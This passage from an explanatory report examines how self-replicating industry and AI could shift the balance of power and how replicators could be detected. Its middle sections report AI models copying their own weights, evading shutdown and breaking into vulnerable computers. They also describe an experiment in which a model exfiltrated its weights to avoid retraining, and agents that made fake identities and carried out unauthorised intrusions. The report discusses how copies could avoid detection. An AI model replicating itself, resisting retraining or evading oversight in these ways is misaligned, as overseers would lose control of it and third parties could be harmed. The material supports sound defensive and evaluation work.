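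Trade makes this harder because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States has 25 percent of world output and cuts itself off, the other 75 percent can outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it cuts itself off. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

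No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But if the economy doubles every year or faster, a determined leader could recover quickly. Davidson finds the spread of technology much harder to dismiss. Copying an invention is easier than making one, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the 20th century. To prevent copying, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, and stop foreigners from stealing them or taking them apart.

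Davidson expects a lot of technology to leak abroad by default, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American company could earn a great deal by having its AI run a German factory, and the robots built there would then be in Germany and could build more. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent such leaks. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to do this, by extending existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power might also do it.

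The leaks that stop one country from dominating also spread self-replicating machines more widely. A government that worries about proliferation and one that wants to rule the world would both try to stop the leaks, so outsiders might find it hard to tell them apart.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The members might foresee this and refuse to form the bloc in the first place. But the risk of a split wouldn't deter a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway, or allies with a strong common ideology.

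Davidson also asks whether one company could come to own more than the rest of the world. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He thinks this is unlikely because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. He also initially thought such a short doubling time was unlikely, but later decided it was more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal.

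His second argument concerns unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would be far stronger than any that stayed on Earth. If each country claimed a share of space in proportion to its economy, their relative positions would stay the same, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that produced 90 percent of world output because of better technology would normally lose that position once others had copied the technology. If it had already claimed 90 percent of the Solar System, the others would have only the remaining 10 percent to use, even with equally good technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of the economy could take much more than 60 percent of the resources.

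### The race for the Sun's energy

JordanStone thinks one power could take control of the long-term future in any of three successive contests, for the Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy. JordanStone guesses that the first contest settles about 70 percent of the outcome and the second about 30 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

The prize in the second stage is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The first collectors would power mines and factories on asteroids, which would make more collectors. In JordanStone's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so if one company invested $500 million at the start, a rival that began four years later would need to invest $40 billion to match it. It is also unclear whether several owners could share the Sun peacefully, because each could move its collectors closer in and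 shade the others'.

The 80-fold gap depends on the rival waiting four years. A swarm growing at that rate doubles about every seven and a half months, so a rival that started only three months late would face a lead of about 30 percent. Any power that could build a swarm would have a strong reason to start as soon as the others did. A long head start is more likely if some powers have agreed not to build one or don't realise that a competitor has begun.

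Davidson doubts that the space stage adds much, since there may be enough room for growth on Earth to decide the outcome first. Under his equation, if the 60–40 world from the earlier example grew 3,000-fold, roughly what sunlight on Earth allows, the leader would have more than 99.9 percent of output before anyone needed to expand into space. But if both sides grew exponentially at the same rate, the split would still be 60–40 when growth on Earth reached its limit, and most of the competition would still be to come. Whether space matters depends largely on whether a bigger economy grows faster, which depends on how well the leader keeps its technology to itself.

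### Growth between the stars

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how many galaxies a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could reach. They propose taking Mercury apart to build the swarm. In their model this takes 31 years, and 99 percent of the material comes in the last four. Electromagnetic guns would then launch self-replicating probes directly at other galaxies, so the probes would need rockets only to slow down. At half the speed of light, they could reach about 116 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they could reach over four billion.

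The title refers to the energy required, which is about six hours of the Sun's total output, or roughly 8 × 10^30 joules. Humanity would take about 14 billion years to use that much at its present rate. A swarm would make this otherwise hopeless project almost trivial, so the first power to control most of the Sun's energy could launch probes on a scale that nobody else could match.

The six-hour figure depends on a very light probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume, by analogy with seeds and other living things, that the replicating part could weigh as little as 30 grams, whereas the 1980 starship concept carried a 450-tonne factory. If everything else grew in proportion, launching probes with a payload that heavy would take about 10,000 years of the Sun's output. Sending them only to nearby stars would take far less energy.

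A launch lead of a few years can decide who gets an empty star system. If two rivals send probes there at the same speed, ten years apart, and the replicators double every year after arrival, the first rival's will have multiplied about a thousandfold before the second's arrive. If the second probe is faster, the advantage of starting early shrinks with distance. A probe at 99 percent of the speed of light reaches a star ten light years away about two and a half years sooner than one at 80 percent, so it can't make up a ten-year delay. Over 10,000 light years, it arrives about 2,400 years sooner. The power that starts first would probably win the nearest stars, but the more distant ones would go to whoever built the fastest probes.

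## Self-replicating AI on Earth's computers: what tests show and how copies could be found

Most estimates put the doubling time of robotic factories at months or years, but in recent tests AI models have set up working copies on other computers in an hour or less. Copying itself is therefore unlikely to limit a digital replicator's spread. It will probably be harder for the replicator to get computers to run on and to keep them once their owners become suspicious.

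### Copying to a computer within reach

Two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. The researchers told each model to replicate itself as a running copy on the same device and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate copy that worked like the original and could keep running after the original stopped. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

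These rates are imprecise because there were so few trials. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 76 percent. Some failures were quite basic. In three trials Llama did not identify what a copy of itself would need, and in one failed trial a system shut down the program running its own model.

The models had a lot of help. The researchers' software let them type commands, read the results and plan several steps ahead. Each model started in the folder that held its own files, on a machine with eight data-centre chips, enough to run two full copies at once. It didn't have to find a computer, pay for one or break into one, and nobody was trying to stop it. In a further demonstration, a system avoided shutdown by copying itself first, but the researchers had added code that told it to do this when the shutdown signal arrived. This shows that a bad actor could build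 such a system, but it isn't evidence that the model would try to avoid shutdown on its own.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the second study, tested many more models. It gave 32 models ten trials each, and 11 could replicate. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in one of its ten trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven. The researchers also describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

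OpenAI and Google had meanwhile reported that their leading models posed little risk of self-replication. Their disagreement with the Fudan researchers is partly about what to test. The companies measured separate skills that a replicator would need, whereas the Fudan researchers tested the whole process on a machine the model could already reach. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that such tests leave out getting into somebody else's computer.

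### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power and money, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. For example, a model may have to pass a financial service's identity checks or rent a cloud company's computers.

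Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups. They count a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works, so a model with only a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would be counted as solving about half of its tasks.

Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real replicator would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60 percent chance of success, a replicator would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.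 It could retry, but each failure might alert somebody.

The models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. A model that can rent a computer but can't keep a copy running on it will not produce a lasting population. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with a test that requires copies to persist and to work in different computing environments. It reports significant obstacles, including trouble retaining earlier information and making decisions when several agents work together.

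AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

### Copying to a computer the model has to break into

In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research asked models to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, a step the Fudan tests left out, and install a working AI model there. The open-weight Qwen models installed copies of themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure how well they can break in and set up an AI, not how well they can replicate themselves.

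| Model | What it installed | Success rate, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | a Qwen model | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | a Qwen model | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | a Qwen model | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | a Qwen model | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | itself | 19% | 9 of 124 |
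| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | itself | 33% | 16 of 59 |

Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. Refusals made a large difference for some other models. GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model each refused in more than half of their runs. But refusals give little protection when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safety training.

The copies could also make more copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. A single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. With one attempt at each, the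 chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand. However, an unnoticed copy can keep trying, so its chances depend largely on how much time it has.

These computers were much easier to break into than most. They lacked the defences that companies normally use, and each had a simple weakness that led the model to the login details it needed. The researchers also told the models which machine to attack. A replicator on the open internet would have to find machines that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck. But they did not train the models for the task, so the results may understate what a determined person could achieve.

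To replicate, a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, would have to steal them or find a way to do without them, which it could try by training a new model to imitate it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a model to reproduce, including teaching a "child" from its own output. Small models can replicate and even evolve, but Hintze concludes that reproduction by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. So for now, a developer can make it very hard for its largest models to replicate by guarding their weights well.

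### Whether models try to replicate

None of these results measures how often a model would replicate when nobody asks it to. AISI found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but other researchers have produced attempts by giving models a reason to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in simulated workplaces without directly telling them to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, more than half tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster.

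Air and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. Current models may therefore have no standing goal of replicating but do so when it serves another goal.

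A model's ability to replicate may affect the balance of power more than its tendency to do so without instructions, because a government or a criminal can order it to replicate.

### How fast a digital population could grow

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls the general threat "rogue replication". It defines this as an AI's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down. Meeting this definition is much harder than copying a file, and each requirement limits how large a population of AI copies can grow.

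A replicator that pays for its own copies must first earn enough to buy each one a place to run. Suppose setting up a copy costs $1,000, and each copy earns $20 a day more than it costs to run. If the copies pool their profits, the population can grow by 2 percent a day and double in about 35 days.

Now suppose defenders find and shut down some of the copies. Let *c* be the cost of setting up a copy, *r* its daily profit, and *s* the share of copies that defenders shut down each day. The daily growth rate is

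*g* = *r*/*c* − *s*.

If defenders shut down 1 percent of the copies a day, the doubling time rises from 35 days to 69. At 2 percent, the population stops growing, and above that it shrinks. An average copy must therefore survive for more than 50 days to pay for its replacement. Defenders can stop this kind of growth without finding every copy quickly, as long as they keep shutting down at least 2 percent a day.

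Earning that $20 may be hard. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, so each copy would have to bring in $44 to $68 a day. Anyone can download the same model, so the copies would compete with legal businesses that offer the same work and don't have to hide. If a copy costs $36 a day to run and earns $56, growth stops once its earnings fall by 36 percent. The copies might cause such a fall by increasing the supply of the service they sell. Fraud might earn more, but its victims would have a reason to report it to the police.

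Even without such obstacles, one copy would take nearly two years to become a million at this pace. Rent for the million copies would then be between $24 million and $48 million a day.

A replicator that steals its computers can grow far faster than one that rents them, but it can't make nearly as many copies. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. If every copy made another each hour and never failed, one copy would become a million in 20 hours, but the replicator would run out of suitable machines long before that. If only 2,000 poorly protected computers had the right chips, it would fill them all in about 11 hours. The number of copies would then fall as owners noticed the intrusion or fixed the weakness that let it in.

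A replicator could steal its first thousand machines and use them to earn money for more. This would save it ten doublings, or almost a year at the slower pace, but only if it could move its copies before the machines' owners removed them.

### METR's doubts about rogue replication, and what has changed

METR considered rogue replication very unlikely in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that looked ahead to April 2026. It relied on the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Even on an aggressive projection, METR expected OpenAI's models to reach no more than about 13 and a half hours by April, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20. It judged even these levels too low for rogue replication.

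One reason was reliability. A replicator hiding from the police and fraud investigators would need to succeed at its tasks more than half the time, and METR expected the tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time to be about a quarter as long as those they could complete half the time. METR also noted that AI agents do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still made disastrous errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

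The 20-hour limit is no longer clearly reassuring. In June, METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test. The model might therefore be below the 20-hour limit or far above it. Even a time horizon above 20 hours wouldn't prove that a model could survive on its own, because METR had argued only that a shorter one was probably not enough.

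In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined whether AI agents inside the companies that make them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

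This is probably the best evidence about the companies' own systems, but the companies had some influence over it. They could quietly leave the project at any time and remove information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that didn't matter much to its conclusions. OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, because its staff had to approve the text before publication.

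Some developers now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate itself no longer delays its release.

### Where someone could notice a copy

The first place to look for copies is the developer's own network, where the company can watch for anyone moving its weights and for agents running without permission. This is the best chance to catch a closed model, because its weights start in one place. Monitoring the network doesn't help with open-weight models, which thousands of people download for legitimate reasons. It also helps for only a limited time. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so an ability that one company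 guards today may be free to download within a year.

A replicator that rents computers needs an account, and a cloud company can check who its customers are. But the RepliBench results suggest that models are best at this stage. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models went further in an AISI test, creating fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. Identity checks that rely on documents and messages may therefore get weaker as models improve. They also miss any replicator that uses a real customer's stolen account or has a human accomplice open a new one.

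Payment records can connect accounts held under different names. For example, an investigator might notice that 500 apparently unrelated customers all receive their income from the same few sources. This method works best against a large population of copies that pay for their own computers. A single copy spending $36 a day looks like a small business, and a replicator that steals its computers makes no payments for them that an investigator could trace.

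Copying also leaves traces on networks and machines. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use, new programs for running AI models, and network scans for other machines. The weights of the larger Qwen model alone take up about 119 gigabytes. But companies that work with AI often move files of that size and start new models. The copies in Palisade's tests also differed in how they transferred files and set themselves up, so recognising one would not necessarily reveal the others.

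False alarms are an even bigger problem here than between rival states, because almost all customers are honest. Suppose 50 of a cloud company's 100,000 customers are rogue copies, and an automatic check flags 90 percent of the rogue copies and 1 percent of the honest customers. It would flag 45 rogue copies and about 1,000 honest customers, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real. Such a check is useful if reviewing the flagged customers takes little effort, but the company can't cut off everyone it flags.

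Large clusters of chips are the easiest thing to find, because their heat and power use can be detected. This helps in finding a rogue replicator that needs a whole data centre, but much less in finding one that hides inside somebody else's. A rogue deployment using a thousandth of a 100,000-chip cluster would have 100 chips, and the cluster's power use would hardly change. Only the operator, who can see which programs are running, has a good chance of finding it.

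Combining these checks makes a replicator more likely to be caught. If it has to pass four of them, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching it, it gets past all four only 24 percent of the time. But the checks belong to different companies, which would have to share what they see, and some replicators can avoid all of them.

### How long discovery takes

A replicator becomes easier to discover as it multiplies. Suppose each copy in the population that doubles every 35 days has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of attracting attention. After about 135 days, when there are 15 copies, there is an even chance that somebody has noticed at least one. Making each copy ten times harder to notice delays this point by less than four months, to about 247 days, when there are 140 copies.

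After the first copy is found, the rest of the population must still be found. If the search misses one copy in 20, the remaining copies take only about five months to restore the population to its previous size.

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how long discovery can take. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20. In August it learned that its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal on June 18, at least 44 days earlier. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to recognise its own agents, so an outsider might have taken longer. AISI was much quicker with the agents that created fake identities, publicly describing their behaviour within about a week of the test, but it was studying those agents at the time.

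In these incidents, agents did things that nobody had authorised. An agent can break into a company or a government portal without copying its weights, and the incidents do not establish that any agent copied its own. They are useful here only as evidence about delay.

Whether such a delay matters depends on how the replicator gets its computers. The population that pays for its computers would grow by about 20 percent in the nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to its discovery, and to 2.4 times its original size in 44 days. If it started small, it would still be small after either delay. But a replicator that steals a new machine every hour has time for more than 200 rounds of copying in nine days, so it would have reached every computer it could break into long before anyone understood what was happening. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the median time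 companies take to detect an intrusion, which is also far too slow. The defenders' best chance against such a replicator is to secure the computers beforehand.

### Small models on private computers

The hardest copies to find are those on computers whose owners willingly host them. Someone who runs a small open-weight model at home needs no cloud account and makes no regular payments except for electricity. There is also no break-in for a victim to report. The smaller Qwen models in Palisade's tests fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Finding every such copy would require inspecting private homes, the kind of intrusion that Toner expects once a dangerous ability becomes cheap.

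Copies that stay hidden this way are fairly weak. A home computer can run only a small model, while the incumbents can run far more copies of the same model, as well as much more capable models in their data centres. To rival a major power, the hidden copies would need a great many private machines or some large clusters, and buying or stealing these would expose them to the checks they had avoided by running on home computers. A hidden replicator is therefore more likely to do damage through crime or sabotage than to overturn a balance of power by numbers alone.

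This protection weakens as small models improve. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 and available only through servers that Anthropic or its partners control, succeeded in 6 percent of Palisade's runs. A year later, a Qwen model that anyone could download and run on a single chip succeeded in 33 percent, excluding refusals. The targets were easy, and the Qwen model may be worse at other tasks that self-replication requires. Even so, an authority that watched only data centres and cloud accounts could have monitored Claude Opus 4 but would miss many copies of the Qwen model.

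## Finding a self-replicating industry in the Solar System and at other stars

A physical replicator is harder to hide than an AI system, which can hide on a home computer because it uses very little power and somebody else built the hardware. The replicator has to dig up, move and process material, and nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. Its exhaust may also reveal it, and so may changes to the orbit and surface of the asteroid it mines.

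### What could reveal a physical replicator

An engine is easier to spot the more mass it accelerates and the faster it does so. Accelerating 1,000 tonnes of machinery to 5 kilometres per second takes at least 1.25 × 10^13 joules. That averages about 145 megawatts (MW) over a day but only 0.4 MW over a year, so a replicator that accelerates slowly can travel with a faint engine. *Colder Wars*, an essay on war in space, claims that telescopes could spot something like the Space Shuttle manoeuvring as far away as the asteroid belt, but gives no source.

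A von Neumann probe is much easier to see when it brakes. Ellery lists gamma rays from an antimatter engine among the possible signs of braking. If the 450-tonne factory in the 1980 starship concept arrived at half the speed of light and took a year to stop, it would lose kinetic energy at an average rate of about 200,000 gigawatts, ten times what humanity uses. A 30-gram probe like the one Armstrong and Sandberg assume, braking from the same speed over the same time, would lose only about 13 megawatts.

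Mining can change an asteroid's orbit. If a replicator throws a million tonnes of material off a billion-tonne asteroid in one direction at one kilometre per second, the asteroid's velocity changes by one metre per second. Within a year, the asteroid could be tens of thousands of kilometres from where astronomers expected it. The effect is a thousand times smaller if the replicator throws off a thousandth as much material, and almost zero if it throws material equally in all directions.

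Odd motion is also hard to interpret. 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the Solar System, accelerated slightly as it left. Gas escaping from its surface as sunlight heated it could have pushed it, but nobody observed any gas. Some researchers proposed that it was a solar sail. Ellery reports that most scientists think it was a natural body.

The marks of mining grow more slowly than the industry. If a pit keeps the same shape, digging out a thousand times as much material makes its area only a hundred times larger. Ellery cites an estimate that finding human-sized artefacts on asteroids would require images with a resolution of 10 centimetres per pixel. Only a spacecraft close to the asteroid could take such images, so telescopes near the Earth must rely mainly on light and heat.

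### The heat of a factory on an asteroid

A dark asteroid one kilometre across, at 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, receives about 187 watts of sunlight per square metre over a disc of 0.79 square kilometres. It absorbs about 0.15 GW and emits the same amount as infrared radiation, at an average temperature of about −104 °C.

A factory with a 10 MW nuclear reactor would add about 7 percent to this heat. Astronomers could easily overlook the increase, because an asteroid 3.4 percent wider would give off just as much extra heat. A 1 GW factory would give off almost seven times as much heat as the asteroid does naturally. If the heat spread evenly, the surface would warm to about 10 °C. The asteroid would look about 30 times brighter at an infrared wavelength of 10 micrometres.

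The factory must grow a hundredfold to go from 10 MW to 1 GW, which takes 6.6 doublings. How often a survey must look again depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to grow from 10 MW to 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 6.6 months |
| 10 days | 66 days |
| 1 day | 6.6 days |

A survey needs several looks in each of these periods, because any one look may miss the factory. If each look has a 70 percent chance of detecting it, three independent looks raise the chance to 97 percent. The survey would therefore have to return about every two years for a factory that doubles yearly, and every three weeks for one that doubles in ten days. Telescopes on Earth could keep the two-year schedule but not the three-week one, because the Sun hides each asteroid in the belt for part of the time. In three months out of sight, a factory that doubles every ten days would grow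 about 500-fold.

A factory is easier to hide on a large asteroid than on a small one. On a body 100 metres across, a 10 MW factory would give off almost seven times the body's natural heat, but on one 10 kilometres across even a 1 GW factory would add only 7 percent. A factory would stand out more far from the Sun, where bodies absorb less sunlight. At 40 times the Earth's distance, a one-kilometre body absorbs only about 0.7 MW, so a 10 MW factory would give off about 15 times the body's natural heat. However, the factory's heat would be about 500 times fainter at the Earth than if it came from an asteroid in the belt at its closest.

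Light that a factory produces is easier to detect at a great distance than sunlight reflected off a rock. Sunlight weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so a rock twice as far away looks 16 times fainter, whereas a lamp looks only four times fainter. *Colder Wars* quotes an estimate by the astronomers Loeb and Turner that today's best telescopes could detect a city as bright as Tokyo at 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. An industry run by robots may not need such lighting, which would make it harder to detect this way.

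One way a replicator could keep its heat from standing out is to run on sunlight. Solar panels laid over an asteroid add no heat if they are as dark as the rock, because the rock would have absorbed the same light anyway. At 20 percent efficiency, panels on a one-kilometre asteroid could supply a factory with about 30 MW. A 1 GW factory would need about 27 square kilometres of panels, 34 times the area of the asteroid's disc, and these would be much easier to see. The heat of a solar-powered replicator may therefore reveal it only once its panels extend beyond the asteroid.

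The replicator can also spread out. A hundred 10 MW factories, each on its own one-kilometre asteroid, use 1 GW in total but add only 7 percent to each asteroid's heat. However, spreading out requires many journeys. As with copies of an AI, having more factories also makes it more likely that somebody notices one, which would probably prompt a search for the rest.

Once there is legitimate industry in space, observers who find a hot asteroid will also need to know which factories have permission to be there and how much power each should use.

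### Why fast replicators are easier to see

A replicator that copies itself faster has to use energy faster, so it gives off more heat for its size. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, worked this out for microscopic machines on Earth. Freitas, who had co-edited the 1980 NASA study of the lunar factory, was responding to fears of "grey goo", a runaway population of tiny machines that would turn all living things into copies of themselves. He called this process ecophagy.

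Freitas estimated that the simplest such machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If heat and travel were no obstacle, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. But he expected each kilogram of new machines to take about 100 megajoules to build, and that energy would warm the planet. If the machines copied themselves slowly enough to warm it by only 4 °C, which he thought was near the smallest rise climate scientists would notice immediately, they would need about 20 months to consume all life. If the planet were allowed to heat to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

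The same reasoning applies to larger machines. If a replicator needs *E* joules to build each kilogram of itself and doubles in time *T*, it uses on average *E*/*T* watts per kilogram. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, a factory that doubles every year uses about 3 watts per kilogram. Starting from 100 tonnes, it reaches 10 MW after five years, when it weighs about 3,000 tonnes. A factory that doubles every month uses 38 watts per kilogram and reaches 10 MW after six weeks, at about 260 tonnes. Observers can therefore find the faster factory while it is smaller, but they have much less time to act.

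More efficient machines would weaken this tradeoff. Freitas cites nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's claim that making a kilogram of replicators might in theory take only 0.1 megajoules. Microscopic replicators could then grow a thousand times faster for the same warming, and the 20 months would become less than a day. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency.

Heat is also little help in finding airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide. Freitas calculated that such "grey dust" could start to block a measurable 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and cover the whole sky after 2.0 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. The dust grows a hundredfold in that time, as the asteroid factory does between 10 MW and 1 GW, but the dust grows much faster, doubling every 32 minutes. Better dust sensors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of its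 final amount, extending the warning to about 14 hours.

Replicators that grow slowly enough to avoid warming the planet would need many years to consume it, and Freitas thought people could find them by sampling soil, water and air. He calculated that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 microscopic inspectors using 10 GW in total. Nobody can build such inspectors, but he also recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellites, which is much more practical.

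Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection if somebody was watching carefully. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his view that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. His calculations show that a fast replicator would probably be conspicuous on Earth, but one in space would have far more room to grow before anyone looked in the right place.

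### What astronomers can find today

Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, but few of the small ones. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives the share found as about 95 percent for those around a kilometre across or larger, 40 percent for those between 140 metres and a kilometre, and 10 percent for those between 45 and 140 metres. Objects close to the Sun are especially hard to see. That region would suit a solar-powered replicator well, since sunlight at Mercury's distance is almost seven times stronger than at the Earth's.

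Undiscovered asteroids are probably much like the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) calls them "known unknowns" because the orbits of known asteroids seem to represent the whole population well, but it makes an exception for objects that arrive from other stars. A von Neumann probe would be one of these, and a rogue replicator might deliberately choose orbits that telescopes cover poorly. So even good statistics about natural asteroids are of little use for predicting where someone might hide a factory.

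The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile found about 11,000 new asteroids in about six weeks of test observations, while all the world's observatories together used to find about 20,000 a year (Discover, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids*, 2026). The new asteroids include 33 that come near the Earth, and the largest of those 33 is about 500 metres across (Williams, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory has Discovered 11,000 New Asteroids*, 2026). In the first years of its main survey, Rubin may find another 11,000 every two or three nights.

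Rubin can photograph the whole southern sky every few days, according to 444's *Több mint 11 ezer új aszteroidát fedezett fel a világ legnagyobb kamerája* (2026), which is often enough to follow a factory that doubles every ten days, unless the Sun hides it. Rubin observes mainly visible light, so its images would reveal large new solar panels but not whether a rock is warm. *Colder Wars* suggests that an attacker could hide an asteroid by coating it with soot. This would make it almost invisible to Rubin, but it would still give off heat. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find near-Earth objects by their infrared radiation, is better suited to finding dark objects and warm factories.

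Rubin will still miss many small objects. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated asteroids on course to hit the Earth. Before impact, Rubin found about 80 percent of those over 140 metres across, but only 27 percent of those between 20 and 50 metres and about 10 percent of those between 10 and 20 metres. It found only 39 percent of the largest group more than a year before impact. A 100-tonne factory might be smaller than any of these asteroids.

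Astronomers also could not notice a few extra small objects by counting, because estimates of the natural population are too uncertain. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) describes a tenfold disagreement about how often objects about 10 metres across hit the Earth, depending on whether researchers count fireballs in the atmosphere or use a model of the asteroid population.

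Much larger bodies can also go unnoticed far from the Sun. In October 2026 Rubin's astronomers announced a possible dwarf planet beyond Pluto, 2026 ED138, which may be up to 1,500 kilometres across, according to *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Gough, 2026). *Colder Wars* estimates that the Kuiper belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune, contains about 70,000 bodies over 100 kilometres across. The much more distant Oort cloud contains most comets.

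Finding the hundred billion comets that Hanson thinks predators could track would take about 60,000 years at Rubin's expected rate of discovery. But a power with replicators could keep doubling its number of telescopes, and after 16 doublings it would have enough to do the work in about a year. The telescopes would have to go out among the comets, because a comet at 10,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun looks about four billion times fainter from Earth than the same comet would in the Kuiper belt. Hanson may well be right that a power that already has a large industry in space could track these comets, but nobody can do so now.

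Finding a replicator doesn't necessarily reveal who made it. *Colder Wars* points out that if someone attacks with objects from the victim's own Kuiper belt, studying the objects may show only that they came from there. A factory built from local rock would be similarly hard to trace, unless its design or communications gave a clue to its maker.

### Searches for other civilisations' machines

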